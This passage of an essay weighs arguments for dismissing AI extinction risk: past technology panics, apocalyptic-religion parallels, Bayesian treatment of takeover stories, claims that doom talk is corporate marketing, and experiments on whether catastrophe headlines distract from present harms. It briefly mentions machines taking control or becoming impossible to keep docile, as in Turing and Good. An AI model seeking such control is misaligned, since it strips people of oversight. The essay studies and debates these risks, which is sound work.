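Specialists objected. The physicist Douglas Hartree wrote to the London *Times* to complain about the phrase "electronic brain". John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's inventors, told a school pupil that a calculating machine can do arithmetic but not algebra. Howard Aiken, who ran Harvard's computing laboratory, said that computers "can't think any more than a stone", according to *The Saturday Evening Post*'s *You're Not Very Smart After All* (1950).

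The popular image of computers as awesome thinking machines outlasted the objections to it. Martin cites surveys from 1963, 1971, 1981 and 1991 in which a significant number of people still held this view and agreed with statements such as one calling computers "strange and frightening". Meanwhile, people used computers for payrolls and weather forecasts, and the feared takeover did not happen. In 1971 a *New York Times* journalist concluded that the computer had not been "anywhere near as harmful as its detractors would have people believe".

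This coverage is a weaker precedent for false alarms than it looks, because it is at least as good an example of exaggerated hope as of exaggerated fear. Time's *The Thinking Machine* did ask whether people would end up serving the machines while human brains grew smaller. But most of the headlines that Martin collected were boasts, and the journalist of 1971 thought that the computer's supporters had been wrong too.

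The headline writers were also wrong mainly about what existing machines could do. Forecasts from the same years were more accurate. Mountbatten expected a machine that could play chess, and another the size of a large desk that would supply information when somebody pressed a few keys. Wiener warned in 1960 that learning machines would develop strategies that baffled their programmers, and they now do.

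In 1946, the people who built computers corrected journalists' exaggerations, whereas in 2026 many of the warnings come from people who build AI. The warnings may still be wrong, but anyone who thinks the public should have listened to the builders in 1946 needs a reason other than press exaggeration to ignore the builders now.

### Panics that fade

Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, gives a more general account of why people keep worrying about new technology. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the several hundred children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema. Other experts later made similar claims about comics, television, video games and social media. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* quotes a much older complaint, Socrates' view that writing would make learners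 forgetful. It also reports that people are less inclined to think a technology corrupts the young if they have experience of it themselves.

Orben divides the cycle into four stages:

1. People become worried about a new technology, often because they assume that it affects everyone in the same way.
2. Politicians gain attention by sharing the worry, and ask scientists to find the answers.
3. Scientists start almost from nothing, because they have no theory that carries over from the last technology.
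4. Before they have finished, something newer becomes popular and the worry moves on to that.

Parents once felt about the radio as parents now feel about phones, which is a good reason to distrust one's own unease about a new device. If fear of AI is only the latest in a cycle of such fears, it will fade once people have lived with AI for long enough, or when a stranger technology comes along.

However, Orben's account also shows why the fading of a fear is poor evidence that it was mistaken. In her cycle, people stop worrying, as parents did about comics, because their attention moves elsewhere, and research does little to reassure them. Orben herself thinks the arrival of harmful technologies is "just a matter of time".

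The cycle also applies to fears of harms short of catastrophe. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* points to "privacy panic cycles" over inventions such as the portable camera, and suggests that some current ethical worries about AI could subside in the same way. A critic who cites past panics to dismiss talk of extinction therefore has to explain why they are not also grounds for dismissing worries about surveillance or deepfakes.

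Orben's cases are mostly about children and their leisure. A fear that the radio makes children nervous has little in common with a forecast that machines will take control of the world, except that both are about something new. Specialists' warnings about physical disasters are closer to that forecast, and some of them were right. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, and in 1985 scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica.

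*Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), an essay on how people discuss risk, retells the story of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that supplied the shuttle's booster rockets, told his managers that the rockets' seals could fail and cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". Six months later, on the eve of a launch in freezing weather, he and four colleagues argued for hours against launching. NASA officials were appalled at the idea of a delay, the company's managers overruled the engineers, and seven astronauts died.

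A slanted list of correct warnings would be as easy to draw up as a slanted list of false alarms. Some warnings are also hard to put on either list, because a warning that people act on can look like a false alarm afterwards. The worst of what chemists feared for the ozone layer never happened, because governments began to phase out the gases that damage it after a treaty in 1987.

Suppose, though, that every past alarm was false. If something has never happened in *n* attempts, an old rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance that it will happen on the next attempt at 1/(*n* + 2). After 20 false alarms, the chance that the next alarm is genuine would be 1/22, or about 4.5%, and after 100 it would still be about 1%. These are not estimates of the risk from AI, because the rule assumes that the new alarm is like the old ones and that nobody knows anything else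 about it. They show only that a long run of false alarms leaves a chance that most people would think much too high when the danger is extinction. Also, no past prediction of human extinction could have been recorded as correct, because nobody would have been left to record it.

A better argument from history is that people have made dangerous technologies safer by learning from accidents, and perhaps they will do the same with AI. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into separate premises. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history. He expected people to have AI assistants that would block manipulation by other AI systems, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. In a different episode, the computer scientist Roman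 Yampolskiy said that people can recover from a cybersecurity failure but would get no second chance after an existential catastrophe.

LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. History supports LeCun's view for failures that people survive, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. But it cannot show that people will have enough small failures to learn from before the worst one happens.

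### The singularity as religion

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci made the fullest case that the singularity resembles a religious belief. He compared popular books by roboticists and futurists, including Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world.

Geraci found the same three elements in the ancient writers and the futurists. Believers feel out of place in a divided world. The ancient writers saw a division between good and evil, while the futurists see one between minds, which could last forever, and bodies, which decay. Believers also expect a perfect world to replace this one soon, and they expect people to live there in new and better bodies, which are glorified in the scriptures and mechanical or digital in Moravec's books. Kurzweil's forecast that people will merge with machines by 2045 has all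 three elements.

Others have extended the comparison to people who fear AI. Price quotes a 2023 *Washington Post* article about students worried by an AI apocalypse. Critics in the article said that claims of such an apocalypse "sound closer to a religion than research".

The parallel could explain things that the technical evidence does not. Nothing about computer chips suggests that the outcome must be either paradise or annihilation, or that it will come within the lifetime of whoever predicts it. If people long for this kind of story, they will find it in whatever their age provides, and those who work with computers will find it in computers. On that view, a clever and sincere engineer could be certain that the end was near without much evidence.

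But the religious pattern fits the hopes about AI much better than the fears. If AI kills everyone, no perfect world follows and nobody gets a new body. The machine in the existential-risk argument does not judge people, and believing in it saves no one. Carlsmith also estimated the probability of catastrophe and later revised his estimate, which prophets don't usually do.

Loose parallels are also easy to find. A critic could describe warnings about climate change in the same terms, with guilt, a call to repent and a coming fire, but this would not change the temperature readings. Whether machines could improve their own designs fast enough to surpass people is an engineering question, and the answer does not depend on how much anyone wants it to happen.

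The parallel with apocalyptic belief can be a reason to give a believer's conviction less weight. If someone would have expected the end of the world in any century, their expecting it in this one is not evidence about AI. Whether that is true of a particular person has to be judged case by case, and one useful test is how they respond when a predicted date passes without the event. Yudkowsky withdrew his early forecast of the singularity, along with the argument behind it. The comparison would better fit someone who always found a reason why the prediction had not really failed.

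### When an origin story matters

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a more exact answer to what such explanations can prove. Let R mean that the risk is real, and S that a culture is full of stories about machines taking over. Then:

P(R given S) = P(S given R) × P(R) / [P(S given R) × P(R) + P(S given not R) × P(not R)]

Someone might think, before considering the stories, that there is a 10% chance the risk is real. If there is a 90% probability that people would tell such stories whether or not the risk is real, because they enjoy stories about monsters and rebellious servants, then Bayes' theorem gives 0.09/(0.09 + 0.81). This is still 10%, so the stories should not change that person's estimate.

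If the stories are somewhat more likely in a world where the risk is real, they are weak evidence for it. This might be so if some writers had noticed a real difficulty with controlling clever servants. If the probability of such stories is 0.9 when the risk is real and 0.6 when it is not, Bayes' rule raises a 10% prior probability of the risk to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.54), or about 14%.

| Chance of the stories if the risk is real | Chance of the stories if it is not | Estimate before | Estimate after |
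|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 10% | 14% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 10% | 7% |

Critics who explain the fear away usually argue that people would have told these stories even if the danger were not real, as in the top row. They may well be right. If so, someone who raised her estimate from 10% to 14% because of the stories should return it to 10%, but she has no reason to go lower. To treat the stories as evidence against the risk, as in the bottom row, a critic would have to show that people are less likely to tell them when the danger is real, and it is hard to see why they would be.

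The middle row is close to the view of skluug, who thinks that stories about rogue AI are popular partly because the idea is plausible. Even if he is right, the gain is only four percentage points over a starting figure of 10%. Most of the disagreement about AI is over that starting figure, which we can't determine by explaining where the stories came from.

### Who gains from talk of doom

The same reasoning applies to statements by people who run AI companies. Some Americans told Politico's pollsters that AI leaders' warnings of extinction were marketing. Several academics have made this charge in more detail.

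In 2023 the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender published an article urging people to focus on the real harm AI causes rather than on "end-of-humanity hype". Critics like them say that talk of existential risk draws attention away from proven harms and suits technology companies, as Hoes and Gilardi (2025) explain in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. These harms include deepfake pornography and computer systems that reproduce society's biases when they make decisions about people.

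A company could gain from talk of doom in several ways. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, and so worth investing in. Regulators who are busy with future machines have less time for the ones on sale today. If only a few experts understand the danger, those who work at the companies seem the natural people to manage it. The editors of *Nature* took up the argument in June 2023. In passages that Price quotes, they compared the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand" and wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation.

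In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) tries to explain why hype about artificial general intelligence, a system that could do any intellectual task a person can, has lasted so long. Ordinary hype collapses when the product disappoints, but this technology has no agreed definition or delivery date, so nobody can show that its promoters have broken a promise. The promises concern the whole future of civilisation, which keeps investors interested for years. Fear also helps sustain the hype, because investors can present a gamble as a duty to protect humanity.

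The critique is also older than ChatGPT. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) reports interviews with 25 scholars from the summer of 2020. The scholars complained that the usual stories present AI as either a threat or a miracle cure, and that this distracts people from what the technology can actually do. They blamed big technology companies as well as journalists and science-fiction writers.

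Most of this work shows only that the theory is coherent. The scholars gave opinions about the public, and Belsunces Gonçalves analysed what people in the industry say but did not measure any effect on investment. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) claims that existential-risk thinking shifts governments towards speculative dangers. But its conclusions come from comparing three texts, one from each side of the debate, and that cannot show what any government did.

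Their texts also cast doubt on the idea that warnings of doom are good for business. The text that warns of extinction comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, and calls for governments to stop AI development or regulate it strictly. The text by an investor, Marc Andreessen, is a manifesto for building as fast as possible. Andreessen treats fear of technology as the enemy and associates it with Frankenstein and the Terminator. If investors profited from the fear, he would have little reason to fight it. Belsunces Gonçalves cites the same manifesto as an example of venture capitalists' politics, but it is difficult to test a theory in which investors gain both by spreading the fear and by mocking it.

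Companies have often tried to calm the fear instead. In the 1950 *Saturday Evening Post* article, IBM's president, Thomas J. Watson, assured readers that machines would not replace scientists. He had a commercial reason, because the image of the awesome thinking machine may, as Martin suggests, have made people slower to accept computers at work. More recently, some people in Britain told Opinium that they were using AI less because of the warnings of September 2026, which is not a result a company would want from its marketing.

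The idea is also much older than AI companies. Turing and Good were not selling AI when they wrote that machines might take control or become impossible to keep docile. Corporate interest might explain why the idea gets so much publicity, but not where it came from. Koçak and colleagues found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk differ mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. Their evidence comes from guests on a single podcast, but the written debate seems to divide the same way. Knowing who pays a speaker doesn't show whether those forecasts or beliefs are correct.

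Still, the critics are right that listeners learn nothing from an executive's warning of catastrophe if he would give it whether or not he believed it. Such a warning is like the stories in the top row of the table. A warning that requires the speaker to give something up is better evidence of sincerity, which is why Coxon's resignation counted for more than another interview with his employer would have. An executive can also be sincerely frightened and still recommend the rules that suit his company best, so it makes sense to be more suspicious of what companies propose than of the claim that there is a danger.

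Price's essay replies to the *Nature* editorial. He argues that the editors ignored a basic principle of safety, not that AI will cause a catastrophe. The principle, which he wants to make as familiar as "correlation is not causation", is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. NASA's managers said they aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 shuttle flights, while its engineers thought the real figure was about one in 100. For a risk to the whole species, Price suggests that even the safety record of airlines, roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, would be a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk. To dismiss the danger, the editors would have had to be almost certain that the worried researchers are wrong, and Price thinks they cannot have had the expertise for that.

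Philosophers have a standard objection to this kind of reasoning, called *Pascal's mugging*. If tiny probabilities of huge disasters always matter, anyone can stop anything by describing a big enough disaster. Price accepts that the objection is reasonable but says it doesn't apply here, because the probabilities researchers give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

That answer assumes the researchers can be trusted, which the critics dispute. Price advises decision-makers to ignore attacks on an expert's motives unless they affect the credibility of the advice, and Bender and Hanna would say their attacks do. Price's own example supports them a little, because Boisjoly was telling his employer's most important customer something it did not want to hear, whereas an AI executive who talks about doom may be helping his company. Price's principle is a strong reason not to dismiss the risk,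 but it doesn't oblige anyone to believe a particular person's account of it.

### Does talk of doom distract people?

Price also asks why people should not worry about both kinds of harm. According to the *distraction hypothesis*, people can't worry about both in practice, because talk of AI catastrophe draws concern away from harms AI does now. Part of this hypothesis is testable, and Hoes and Gilardi tested it in 2024 in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

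Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read only about catastrophic risks from AI, another only about present harms and the third only about benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in how they were written. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much those outcomes would matter.

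The table shows how the ratings of people who read about catastrophe differed from those of the control group. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some results will look significant by chance. The last column gives p-values adjusted for this. By convention, a result is considered significant if its adjusted p-value is below 0.05.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
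|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
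| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings for those harms should have fallen. Six of the seven ratings rose instead, though only one rise was significant.

The exception is the second experiment, in which people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that just misses significance. The distraction hypothesis predicts such a fall, since bias in hiring may seem trivial to someone who has just been reading about extinction. But the fall did not reappear in the third experiment, which was larger. Judging from the p-values, that experiment is hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, though a smaller effect remains possible.

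People in the third experiment were also already more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe. Even after reading about catastrophe, they thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm as roughly equal. Many of them probably gave high marks to anything that sounded bad, and a scale that stops at ten left no room to show that one outcome was far worse. The ratings therefore probably don't mean that they thought human extinction would matter about as much as misinformation or job losses.

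Hoes and Gilardi asked people to rate their concern on a scale, where a person can give ten to both extinction and deepfakes, but the critics are talking about limited resources such as money, newspaper space and legislators' time. The ratings, taken a few minutes after people had read some headlines, cannot show whether years of warnings have changed what governments regulate or what foundations pay for.

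The evidence from 2023, when the warnings first became prominent, is mixed. At the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four discussions about risk were on subjects related to catastrophe, and one was on democracy, human rights and fairness. But the executive order that Biden signed two days before the summit covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as extreme dangers. In August, three months after leading researchers' public statement on the risk of extinction, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, up from $570,000 in its previous grant to the group.

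Nobody knows how large that grant would have been, or what the order would have contained, if no one had mentioned extinction. A committee with time for twenty hearings a year must drop one on hiring software for each one it adds on extinction, unless fear of extinction leads it to hold more hearings on AI overall. Researchers could count hearings, laws and grants before and after the warnings of 2023. But ChatGPT had come out only six months earlier and made people more interested in every kind of AI risk, so researchers would also need to compare countries where the warnings got a lot of attention with countries where they got little.
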